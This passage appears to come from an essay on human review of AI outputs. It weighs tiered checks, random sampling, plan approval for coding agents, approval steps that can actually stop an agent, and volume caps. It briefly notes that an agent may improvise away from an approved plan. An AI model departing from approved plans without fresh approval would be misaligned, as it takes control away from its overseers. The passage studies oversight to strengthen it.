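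| Limits on volume | Every output, but fewer of them | The faults that reviewers miss even when they have time |

Sorting outputs into tiers makes sense because a check is worth more where an error would do more harm. But the sorting may repeat the AI's mistake. In the simulated inbox, one draft treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Software that sorted messages by reading the drafts might have classed that message as routine. It would be safer to sort by the patient's own message, or by facts that don't depend on the draft, such as the patient's age and medical conditions. Most of FINRA's proposed factors are independent in this way. For example, a firm can tell how complex a product is without knowing whether the advertisement describes it correctly.

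A random sample is good for estimating how often ordinary errors occur, but not for ruling out rare ones. Suppose a company sends 60,000 messages a year, checks 300 at random and finds nothing wrong. Even if its reviewers never miss an error, it can be only about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and a rate just under that would mean nearly 600 faulty messages a year. Sampling works best as a test of another method, as when the ASA checked some of the ads that its software hadn't flagged.

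Approving a plan lets a person make one important decision instead of many small ones, and Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands. But a plan, like a film's script report, can't cover what turns up later. An agent may discover halfway through a task that the approved plan won't work, and improvise, so someone has to decide which departures from the plan require a new approval.

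The approval step must also be able to stop the agent. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that prevents the rejected action. Jarmak recommends giving agents more freedom in one class of action at a time, and always requiring approval for some actions. A year of editing files safely is little evidence that an agent should be allowed to move money.

The simplest way to keep the workload within review capacity, *C*, is to limit volume, but the limit has to be low enough to matter. In 2023, amid concern about AI-generated books, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. That may stop someone from uploading hundreds of books at once, but it still allows more than 1,000 a year, far more than anyone could edit carefully. A clinic could allow only as many AI-drafted replies as its doctors have time to check. Some patients would wait longer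 for a reply unless the doctors could answer the remaining messages without drafts.
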